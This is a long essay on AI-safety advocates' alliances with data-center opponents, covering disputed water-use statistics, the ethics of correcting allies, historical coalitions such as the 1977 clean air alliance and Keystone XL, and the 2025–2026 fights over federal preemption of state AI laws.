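Data centers use little of the country's water. *Thirst for Data*, by Anderson and Stellato, puts their direct use in 2023 at 17.4 billion gallons, mainly for cooling. Power plants consumed about 211 billion more to generate their electricity. Americans consume about 132 billion gallons of fresh water a day, according to a post by Masley that Willison (2025) quotes. By these figures, direct use was about 0.04 percent of national consumption, and direct use and electricity together were about 0.5 percent. Masley's own estimate is lower,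 at 0.2 percent, probably because he objects to counting all the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs.

These shares have presumably grown since 2023. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. But some popular claims now overstate AI's use of resources. Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, once estimated that a chatbot used half a liter of water to draft a short email. Knowable Magazine's *How Much of a Problem Is AI's Water Use?* reports that he now says newer models are more efficient. In 2025, Google estimated that its chatbot used five drops of water to answer a typical question.

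A town can't judge from national shares whether it has enough water. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collects figures for 65 facilities worldwide, probably large ones. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, near the bottom of the range that WIRED (2025) gives for an American golf course. The largest user withdrew 3.9 million gallons a day. The farmers who sued in Wolcott, Indiana, had heard an even larger figure for the site near their home, but it may be a maximum rather than an average.

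Peak use matters, though, because a water utility must be able to supply everyone on the hottest day of the year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Ren co-wrote, finds that a data center's use on its peak day is often six times its average. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), a Microsoft facility in Wisconsin requested 700,000 gallons for its peak day, about 30 times its average use of 23,000. The company could cite the average and its opponents the peak without either saying anything false.

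The worry about water is sound in some places. A data center asked Newton County, Georgia, for six million gallons a day, possibly all of the county's spare supply, and a representative of the county's water authority replied that "we just don't have the water". Google's data centers in The Dalles, a drought-prone town in Oregon, used about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the town's total. Cooley and Shimabuku also cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two-thirds of the data centers built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress.

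The man at the meeting could therefore be badly wrong in one town and nearly right in another. Masley's main post on the subject is called *The AI water issue is fake*. An advocate who told people in Newton County that the issue is fake would also be repeating a claim she hadn't checked.

### The error in *Empire of AI*

The best-known false figure comes from *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a data center Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, Masley (2025) pointed out that this would mean each resident used only about 0.2 liters a day, a tenth of what an adult needs to drink.

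Hao had relied on a Chilean government document that gave the town's water use in liters when the numbers were in cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. After Masley raised questions, Hao and a Chilean collaborator confirmed the mistake. Hao (2025) published a correction in December that thanked him and showed the arithmetic. Google's environmental filing allowed for 169 liters a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year, and residents had used 5.10 billion in 2019. The book now says that the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

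She also corrected a projection of AI's worldwide water use. She had written that AI could "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons a year by 2027, but that was the amount withdrawn, including by power plants, which return most of it. The study she cited projected that only about a tenth would evaporate.

Masley had claimed that the Cerrillos figure was about 4,500 times too high. He got this larger number by assuming that the site would use around a fifth of its permitted maximum, as Google's data centers in The Dalles had done under a similar limit. Hao kept the maximum because researchers haven't agreed on a discount and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Her caution looks reasonable because the 2025 figure for The Dalles is twice Masley's figure of 275 million gallons a year.

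Masley praised Hao for the corrections. Even after the correction, the residents had reason to object, since one building that could use as much water as the whole town is a serious matter during a long drought. Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

Hao believed the figure when she published it, so she made an honest mistake. Anyone who has read the correction and still repeats the old figure is knowingly using a false claim.

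### Masley's case for honesty

According to WIRED, Masley heads an effective altruism organization in Washington. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and it includes many safety advocates. Masley writes that people often ask him why he doesn't go along with the water claims for the sake of AI safety. He answers partly that the data center backlash does little to slow AI and may win politicians credit for the wrong laws. But he also thinks that using false claims would be a mistake even if the backlash were useful.

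His main reason is that safety advocates already ask people to believe unusual things. They say that machines may outthink humanity within a lifetime and that this could end in disaster. Listeners know that people with extreme beliefs sometimes use them as an excuse to break ordinary rules, and an advocate who misleads them about water confirms that suspicion. She also loses more than a residents' group would. If the residents are wrong about water, their neighbors can still hear the cooling fans, but nobody can observe a future superintelligence, so she depends much more on being trusted.

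Masley also expects false claims to attract careless supporters. AI safety requires people to judge very uncertain matters and to change their minds, and he doubts that people who won't question a bad statistic will do this well. He offers no evidence beyond his own experience, though the worry resembles Leicht's about movements that cannot change their demands.

False claims may also encourage the view that AI is useless and therefore harmless. Masley kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot because they had heard it was terrible for the environment. They had not seen how quickly the models were improving, and he considers that rapid improvement the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. But more use might not make people more worried. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country, although the non-users may have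 been thinking of cheating or lost jobs rather than machines too powerful to control.

Finally, he worries about the effect on public debate as a whole. He imagines someone in the 1930s who realizes that nuclear weapons are possible. If that person wins support with rhetorical tricks, people with other theories will do the same, and by the time the weapons exist everyone will be too committed to their own side to adjust.

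Masley does not accuse safety advocates of lying. He writes that he knows of no AI safety group that uses the bad water statistics to recruit people, and that most groups he knows will explain the statistics' flaws if asked. He also says that nobody senior in the field has asked him to keep quiet. He belongs to this community and admits that he wants to show it at its best, so he might be slow to hear of exceptions.

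### The case against correcting allies

Few people publicly defend using false claims, but there are serious reasons to doubt that honesty helps a campaign succeed. One of Masley's admirers commented under his post that it is hard to show that honesty helps in public debate, because people invent things about effective altruists anyway. Hao's figure was in print for months before Masley noticed the error, and as far as he knows he was the first to do so. In Howell Township, where most speakers raised concerns about water, officials adopted a six-month moratorium and the developer later withdrew. The electricity argument might have worked just as well, but campaigners have little reason to check once they have won.

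The other side doesn't hold itself to Masley's standard either. Companies often use nondisclosure agreements to hide basic facts about their projects. In 2022 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, fought The Oregonian newspaper for months to keep a Google data center's water use secret, calling it a "trade secret". When Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT question uses a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, he didn't define an average question or say whether he had counted training. The leaders of an industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, wrote that data centers use less water than America's golf courses. That may well be true, but a national comparison doesn't show how a data center affects the water supply of a city like The Dalles.

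Public corrections also give the industry arguments to use. The same coalition shared one of Masley's posts about energy prices. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, cites him to argue that data centers often benefit local water systems. Masley keeps a long disclaimer on his site to answer accusations that companies pay him. Safety groups already face suspicion that they serve AI companies, and correcting residents in front of a developer would add to it.

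Appealing to the stakes would excuse almost any lie. Someone who believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone could reasonably ask why a false statement about water matters in comparison. But other people can see that the same reasoning would excuse exaggerating the risk, so they would have to wonder whether the 10 percent figure was also chosen for its effect.

Safety advocates are less likely to get away with a false claim than a group that needs to win one vote next month. They want laws that officials will enforce for decades, and they will have to keep persuading legislators who remember what the advocates said before.

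### Arguing openly from someone else's beliefs

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), John Rawls describes an honest way to use a premise one doesn't hold, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what she believes to be another person's religious or philosophical doctrine and tries to show that it gives him grounds to accept a fair political principle. For example, a nonbeliever might suggest to a believer that religious toleration is one of the limits God sets on human liberty. She offers this as something he could accept, without asserting it herself.

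Rawls requires conjecture, or arguing from premises that other people hold, to be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker must explain her intentions and say that she doesn't hold the premises herself. An atheist who worries about AI could tell a conservative Christian, "I don't believe that God gave people dominion over the earth, but if you do, you have a reason to oppose machines that could take it from them." If the atheist pretended to share the Christian's faith, she would fail Rawls's test even if her argument were valid.

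Micah Schwartzman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has developed the idea and answered several objections to it. One is that an outsider may lack the authority to say what another person's beliefs imply. A coalition can often avoid this problem by letting a pastor make the case to other Christians. The pastor can also explain to allies who don't share his faith how it leads him to the same principle they support. Rawls calls this declaration and thinks it reassures people who hold different doctrines.

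Conjecture works less well for claims about water use, because Rawls was writing about doctrines, which can't be settled by measurement as water use can. If the advocate has good evidence that the man's figure is wrong, it isn't quite enough to say that she doesn't share his view and then build on it. She should also tell him why she doubts the figure.

### The acts in dispute

None of the supporters of a broad coalition discussed so far defends repeating a claim one knows to be false, so they and Masley don't really disagree about that. Neither side has an obvious reason to object to conjecture, either. Masley also says it would be ridiculous to shun people who are wrong about water, and he wants safety advocates to build bridges with them. Phil Hazelden, the programmer who disliked the joint protest in London, is more reluctant to stand beside such allies, but he thinks groups with deep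 disagreements should be able to work together. He complained that the other group didn't seem to be cooperating with him.

They disagree about whether advocates may stay silent when others make a claim the advocates don't believe. Masley wants safety advocates to push back politely, partly so that the public can tell them apart from the general backlash. A coalition organizer would rather let the claim pass, or correct it in private. Advocates who correct others in public would also have to accept being corrected. Some critics of corporate power consider extinction warnings false, and an advocate who corrects them about water has little reason to object when they call her warnings hype, as the article on Pull the Plug's website did.

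Correcting an ally may do less harm than organizers fear. Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy center at Arizona State University, says in Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint* (2026) that worries about water are largely a "substitute" for concerns about a fast-developing industry. If she is right, the man at the meeting will still distrust the company after he learns that his figure is wrong. An accurate figure is also more useful to residents who really are worried about water. A developer's engineer can easily embarrass someone who says that a site like the one in Wisconsin will drain the town, because that site uses only 23,000 gallons on an average day. The engineer would have more trouble with a resident who asked, at the advocate's suggestion, how much water the site will need on the hottest day of the year.

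## How earlier coalitions with different motives fared

Coalitions of people who want the same measure for different reasons are much older than the AI backlash. Three American ones, on clean air, trade and energy, won part of what they wanted. The outcomes seem to have depended mainly on who wrote the law, whether somebody could win over one partner with a separate deal, and whether the partners were trying to stop something or create it. Three cases can't establish a rule, and other causes affected each of them.

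### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known explanation of how such coalitions get laws passed. He reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s and expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that some companies were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

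The economist Bruce Yandle concluded that some companies wanted regulation because it protected them from competition. His example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because people who couldn't buy alcohol legally would buy it from them. Politicians got a respectable public reason for the law from the Baptists and a share of the profits from the bootleggers.

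Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care about a rule's details, not its principle. Baptists might also back a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would oppose it because they want fewer competitors and just as many drinkers. Bootleggers can also rely on the Baptists to make sure the authorities enforce the Sunday closing law.

In the early 1990s, protections for the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so much that its profit in one quarter was 81 percent higher than a year earlier. A data center moratorium could similarly benefit companies that already have large data centers.

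Yandle writes that once people learn the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere". This is partly a weakness of the theory, because almost any law makes money for somebody, and a company that profits from a rule may have played no part in passing it. But the theory has impressed other regulators. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by an economist who served in several administrations, also finds the pattern universal, though it finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary with the administration.

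### A side payment in numbers

Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists both gain from the law they support. Many of AI's opponents have instead come together because they would all lose from the same proposal, and the other side can break up that kind of alliance fairly easily.

Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would override state AI laws and speed up data center permits. The bill and the numbers are invented. A negative number means a group would rather have no bill.

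| Group | Bill alone | Bill with relief on power bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety advocates | −3 | −3 |
| Residents | −2 | −2 + 3 = +1 |
| Unions | −2 | −2 |

All three groups oppose the original bill. They don't have to agree on what Congress should do instead, because they win if it does nothing. Then the sponsors add relief on power bills, worth 3 to residents and nothing to anyone else. Residents now gain 1 from the bill and leave the alliance, although the three groups together still lose 4. The other two groups are as badly off as before and have lost the partner with the most voters.

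The sponsors have little reason to make this offer to safety advocates, who want to keep the state laws that the bill is supposed to override. Winning the advocates over would take more than 3. Cheaper electricity costs the sponsors money but leaves the rest of the bill intact.

To pass a law of their own, the allies would need each group to gain enough to make campaigning worthwhile. Suppose an audit law is worth 3 to safety advocates and 0 to residents and unions, and a serious campaign uses resources worth 1 from each group. Residents and unions would lose 1 by helping, so they would not campaign. Safety advocates could add a rule on electricity rates for the residents and a labor clause for the unions. But each addition may bring in new opponents, and in the final negotiations the allies would have to decide whose clause to give up, a choice that a coalition formed only to block a law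 does not face.

Safety advocates could protect the alliance by first helping residents win relief in a separate law. The sponsors' offer would then be worth nothing to residents, who would still lose 2 from the bill. This works only if residents also dislike the bill for another reason, such as noise. If they cared only about their power bills, the separate law would satisfy them just as the sponsors' offer would have.

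### The scrubber rule of 1977

Yandle considers the federal clean air law of 1977 the best illustration of his theory as applied to rules that prescribe a technology. Coal-burning power plants give off sulfur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. A plant can reduce it by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust gas, or by burning coal with less sulfur. Low-sulfur coal came mostly from the West, while much of the coal in the Midwest and Appalachia was high in sulfur.

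In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A plant could meet the limit by burning coal that would give off 1 pound, or by burning coal that would give off 4 pounds and using a scrubber to remove 70 percent of the sulfur dioxide. Much western coal was low enough in sulfur to need no scrubber, so utilities as far east as Illinois began to buy it, which alarmed eastern mine owners and the miners' union.

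When Congress reopened the law in 1976, it had to decide whether to lower the limit and whether to require scrubbers on every new plant. Regulation's *The Clean Air Act*, a summary of research by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School, explains who stood where on the four combinations:

| | Scrubbers on every new plant | Scrubbers optional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower limit | Environmentalists' first choice; utilities and eastern coal opposed it | Cheaper and cleaner, but eastern coal would lose customers |
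| Limit stays at 1.2 | The combination that won | Environmentalists and eastern coal opposed it |

Eastern coal interests backed a requirement that every new power plant have a scrubber, one of the most expensive forms of pollution control available. A Midwestern utility that needed a scrubber anyway had little reason to pay for cleaner coal from Wyoming when it could burn the cheap, dirty coal nearby. The United Mine Workers lobbied for the requirement alongside the National Clean Air Coalition.

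Environmentalists had their own reasons for wanting scrubbers. Utilities had proposed to control pollution only on days when the air was bad, which would have been hard to check, but anyone could see whether a plant had a scrubber. Scrubbers would also keep the air clean in the West, where plants already burned low-sulfur coal. But in the Midwest, requiring them removed the incentive to use low-sulfur coal. Some environmentalists even took up their partners' arguments. A Sierra Club spokesman complained that high-sulfur coal from the East was having trouble finding buyers.

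The partners never asked Congress to vote on a plain requirement for scrubbers. They settled for ambiguous wording in the law and a phrase favoring "locally available coal", and filled the committee report with calls to protect eastern coal. House staff wrote much of this. Ackerman and Hassler warn that courts and agencies may later treat such reports as evidence of what Congress intended, even on points that would have lost an open vote.

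The economist Crandall, writing in 1984, thought the clean air laws of the 1970s had come from an alliance of environmentalists, high-sulfur coal producers and defenders of declining industries. Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, list the winners and losers in 1977. Environmentalists got a stricter standard for new plants, and high-sulfur coal producers kept their market. Utilities in the Midwest and Northeast also benefited, because their old plants remained lightly regulated and they needed few new ones. Fast-growing western states lost most, because they had to install expensive equipment to clean coal that was already fairly clean.

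How much the environment lost is disputed. Brady (1982), reviewing Ackerman and Hassler's book *Clean Coal/Dirty Air*, quotes their conclusion that the policy would cost the public "tens of billions of dollars" for results that other methods could achieve more cheaply. Smith and Randle, in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, replied that Ackerman and Hassler had attacked a version the EPA proposed in 1978 but never adopted. The final 1979 standard let plants burning low-sulfur coal remove 70 percent of the sulfur instead of 90. Smith and Randle cited projections that by 1995 it would reduce national emissions 14 percent below the level expected under the 1971 standard. In the Midwest, the 1978 proposal would have added 171,000 tons a year, but the final version would remove 186,000.

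Smith worked at the EPA and had managed one of the studies they used. The projected improvement in the Midwest also depended on a cheaper kind of scrubber that utilities were only starting to build. Still, their reply weakens the simplest account, that environmentalists were tricked into making the air dirtier. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998) say more cautiously that the 1977 rule "may well have dirtied the air on balance". It encouraged utilities to burn high-sulfur coal and to keep old plants running. By 1985, 83 percent of power plants' sulfur dioxide came from units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants, although the 1970 law had already given utilities a reason to keep those units.

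The partners soon disagreed about how strict the standard should be. According to Ackerman and Hassler, some EPA officials proposed a much lower limit while writing the 1979 standard. Environmentalists would have counted that as a victory, but eastern coal interests fought it because even a scrubber could not have brought the dirtiest coal below the limit. The EPA kept the maximum at 1.2 pounds. Environmentalists sued, arguing that the standard was too lax, and lost in 1981.

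In the 1980s environmentalists wanted a law against acid rain, but their former partners, the states that produced high-sulfur coal, generally opposed any new controls. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate's Democrats, kept acid rain bills from passing the Senate. President Reagan also opposed such bills, and a powerful House chairman blocked them to protect carmakers.

In 1990, Congress passed an acid rain law that capped total emissions and let each utility decide how to reduce its own. Senator Byrd proposed generous aid for high-sulfur coal miners who would lose their jobs, but the Senate rejected it by one vote. President George H. W. Bush had threatened to veto any bill that included the aid, yet two Republican senators with no high-sulfur miners in their states voted for it. Joskow and Schmalensee think the two senators hoped to provoke the veto and kill the whole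 bill. Schmalensee may be biased because he had helped negotiate for the administration, which opposed the aid, but the explanation fits the senators' poor records on labor and the environment.

Congress authorized $250 million for displaced workers in general, but by May 1995 the government had spent less than $29 million of it. Residents or unions promised help in exchange for supporting an AI bill might want to secure the money before giving their support.

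Under the 1990 law, many utilities switched to the low-sulfur coal that the 1977 alliance had discouraged. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, credit much of this switch to railroad deregulation, which had made western coal cheap to transport. Power plants' emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, even though they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. The requirement to remove a fixed percentage of sulfur outlasted the alliance that had won it. The 1990 law directed the EPA to replace it within three years, but the agency hadn't done so as of January 1998.

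The outcome of this case depended on who wrote the text. Experienced lawyers did not protect environmental groups in 1977, so safety advocates would be wrong to assume that their technical knowledge will protect them. They would need to stay involved while committee staff draft their report and an agency writes the rule, and to decide beforehand which wording would make them abandon the bill.

### Labor and environmentalists from Seattle to Keystone XL

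In November 1999, tens of thousands of people protested against a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle. Union members marched because they feared losing jobs to countries with low wages and weak labor rights. Environmentalists, some of them dressed as sea turtles, objected that trade rulings were undermining wildlife protection laws. Reporters called the alliance "Teamsters and turtles".

The marchers at the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle didn't need a common trade policy to oppose a new round of trade talks. They had an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning they agreed on an outcome but not on the reasons for it, and that was enough for the week. The meeting collapsed without starting the talks. The protests contributed, but the governments were also divided over farm subsidies and the demands of poorer countries. They started a new round two years later in Qatar.

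Some unions and environmental groups tried to make the alliance permanent. In 2006 the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance to promote jobs in clean energy, and other unions joined, including the Laborers, who represent construction workers. The partnership had already shown some strain in 2001, when the Teamsters supported oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge.

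Keystone XL was a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada toward refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. Environmentalists opposed it because of climate change and the risk of spills. In 2010 the developer, TransCanada, signed a labor agreement with several unions, including the Laborers and the Teamsters, that guaranteed their members much of the work. The next year, two transit workers' unions, whose members would not have built the pipeline, opposed it. In January 2012, after President Obama rejected the first application, the Laborers left the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, and their president attacked other unions for siding with "job killers".

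The deciding feature here was that the developer could make a deal with one partner separately. TransCanada didn't have to make the pipeline better for the climate or offer the environmentalists anything. The construction unions' agreements with data center developers work in much the same way, and the nurses who support a moratorium are in a similar position to the transit workers.

Even so, the developer never finished the pipeline. Environmentalists found other allies, such as Nebraska ranchers who didn't want it on their land and Native American nations defending their water and treaty rights. Obama rejected the project again in 2015, President Trump revived it, and President Biden revoked its permit in 2021. A coalition trying to block something can survive losing a partner if it has enough others and delay works in its favor. A campaign for a new law would have had more trouble replacing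 the unions, because it would have needed the votes they could influence in Congress.

### Nuclear plants and nuclear weapons

Opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s had at least as many motives as opponents of AI do now. People who lived near proposed reactors feared an accident, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Consumer groups objected to the cost of the plants, which electricity customers would have to pay. Peace activists opposed civilian reactors because the same industry and knowledge could help produce nuclear weapons.

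Each motive gave opponents of nuclear power a different way to stop a plant. Residents could challenge its license, consumer groups could ask state regulators to keep its cost off customers' bills, and activists could occupy the site. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1977. Seabrook's first reactor opened in 1990, but the owners canceled the second. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham plant but never ran it commercially, largely because the county refused to help plan an evacuation.

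American utilities canceled more than a hundred reactor orders in these years, only partly because of the opposition. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and many projects were badly managed. But opponents could do serious financial damage even when they lost in court, because delay is expensive for a company that has borrowed billions of dollars.

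The victory may also have done harm similar to leakage. Joskow and Schmalensee note that in the late 1970s nuclear power was the preferred choice for new capacity in the East, the South and parts of the Midwest. Utilities presumably burned more coal than they would have if the canceled reactors had been built.

Many of the same activists campaigned against nuclear weapons, with much less success. In June 1982 perhaps a million people gathered in New York to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their arsenals. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution the next year, but the United States began placing new missiles in Europe that fall. The two governments made deep cuts only later, in treaties that depended heavily on a change of leadership in Moscow. Historians still argue about how much the protests helped.

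The nuclear coalition had more success against power plants than against weapons because of what each goal required. Both the crowds and the polls showed strong public support for the weapons campaign, with huge turnouts and majority backing. But while a county, a court or a bank worried about the risk could stop a power plant, no local body could stop a warhead, and a freeze required two rival governments to agree on a treaty that let each check the other's compliance. Limits on data centers are like the campaign against power plants in this respect, while an international pause on frontier AI is much closer to the freeze. A coalition that is very good at winning limits on data centers could therefore be of little use in securing a pause. National rules on testing fall between the two, because they need Congress to act but don't need a foreign government's consent.

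### What keeps a coalition together

Sociologists have compared many more coalitions than these. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, review the research and identify five factors that affect whether coalitions form: social ties between the groups, suitable organizational structures, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. They write that movements rely on coalitions to mobilize enough people to succeed. Gawerc (2020), in *Diverse social movement coalitions*, likewise ranks coalitions among movements' most important tactical tools.

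ORS Impact (2025), a research firm, reviewed the literature for a funder of criminal justice campaigns. Drawing on Van Dyke and Amos, it says that groups in a loose affiliation may need less shared ideology than groups that work together constantly. If so, safety advocates and residents have a better chance of keeping up an occasional joint campaign than a merged organization with weekly meetings.

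The review also cites a finding that coalition members offer better terms to people who share their beliefs. A safety group might therefore get less from an alliance with critics of corporate power than, say, a consumer group of the same size would. Neither finding is about AI, and the first is tentative.

Threats help bring unlike groups together. In an earlier study of protest on American campuses between 1930 and 1990, Nella Van Dyke found that larger threats, which affected several groups, led different movements to join forces, while local threats mostly united groups within one movement. The data center backlash seems to involve both kinds of threat, because each project threatens one town and AI threatens many kinds of people. The finding also suggests why coalitions formed to block something often break up after they win, since the threat is gone.

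### When extremists help moderates

A broad coalition usually includes people whose methods embarrass the others. Sociologists call the influence of these radicals on a movement's moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates. Herbert Haines, who introduced the term, found in the 1980s that donations to moderate civil rights organizations had risen in the 1960s as other Black activists became more radical. Donors could have had other reasons for giving more, so later researchers turned to experiments.

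In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group that varied. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

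Despite that result, extreme tactics may not help a movement as a whole. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, reduced people's support for the movement behind them. The two studies are compatible if the public can tell the moderates from the radicals and blames the radicals.

A British survey suggests this can happen outside an experiment. Researchers including Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab questioned the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the survey had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it can't rule out other explanations.

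For AI safety, the finding about demands may matter more than the one about tactics, because PauseAI wants something radical but forbids violence. If the experiments carry over, its call for a pause would do little to help or harm the groups asking for audits. That finding doesn't cover an attack like the one on Sam Altman's home, which was far more extreme than the property damage in most of these studies.

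The 2022 experiments also leave open Leicht's objection about shared funders. Participants read about two distinct groups, and the researchers did not test what would happen if people learned that the groups had the same donors.

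## The AI coalitions of 2025 and 2026

The alliances between safety advocates and AI's other opponents are young, but they have already faced some of the strains that broke up older coalitions. The alliance against federal preemption of state AI laws has lasted longest, while an attempt to unite the left and the right in one organization lasted about two months.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

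In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate's weaker version, a state that regulated AI would only have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

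The opponents had many reasons, and the risk of catastrophe was not prominent among them. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, spoke of her long work with state legislators and parents. Her Democratic cosponsor, Maria Cantwell, wanted states to be able to address robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. More than 260 state legislators objected, according to StateScoop. The association of state technology chiefs also objected, saying the ban would have made it harder for its members to deliver services. Consumer groups had their members call senators.

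Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main defender, blamed its defeat on China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", among others. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who also opposed it. Cruz voted to remove the ban after his attempt at a compromise failed, so the 99-1 margin is a poor guide to how many senators cared about state AI laws.

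That compromise came closer to splitting the opposition than the final count suggests. According to IAPP, Blackburn had agreed with Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. Children's online safety was her own cause. Less than 24 hours later she backed out, saying that the deal could lead to greater harm. The deal was much like the relief on power bills in the invented example of a side payment, because it gave one opponent what she wanted and did little for the rest. It did not exempt state laws on frontier models.

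It is hard to measure how much safety groups contributed. PauseAI campaigned against the ban, and Encode claims to have built the coalition that defeated this attempt and later ones. But so many Republican state officials disliked the ban that it would probably have failed without any safety group. Their objections also make it easier to believe Leicht's explanation that senators thought the opposition was genuine.

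### Preemption after the vote

After Congress refused to restrict state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. His order of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, contested each of these moves, arguing that only Congress can override state law.

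EPIC may be right about the law, but Colorado changed its 2024 AI act before a court could decide. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the act. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices, which EPIC says removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The alliance that won in the Senate had to persuade a hundred senators before a single vote, and it has no obvious way to repeat that success when the other side sues one state at a time.

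On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Safety advocates had long wanted such audits, but the freeze would have hurt people who relied on the states. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

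Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that at least one safety group also objected to the draft, complaining that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". That complaint is about what the draft offered in return for preemption, so the group might accept the freeze on state laws as part of a stronger bill. Its union allies would then have to fight the freeze without it.

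The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, proposed a different trade. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that deploy AI and enforce their general laws. A parents' group or a union could therefore still get much of what it wanted from the states. The laws that Encode helped with in California, New York and Illinois were in the three restricted areas. Safety advocates would get federal rules in return, and whether that is a good bargain depends on how strong those rules are and how long they last.

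Trahan changed the terms after the November elections gave Democrats the House. Under the outline she released on November 19, the federal law would set only a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls this "floor preemption" and notes that the full text is not out. The new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The Massachusetts voters who petitioned Trahan against preemption may have influenced her, but a simpler explanation is that the new Democratic majority no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House.

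Opponents of preemption have begun to say what they would leave to the federal government, and their answers differ. On November 22, the National Governors Association asked Congress to handle risks of national and international scope and to leave the protection of consumers, workers and children to the states, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, similarly said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, at a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections any state has.

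Under the governors' division, the federal government would regulate frontier models. This would suit safety advocates if Congress passed a strong law, but otherwise they would have very little. Fiefia's own position shows that the division isn't settled, because he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objects to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

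### The Pro-Human AI Declaration
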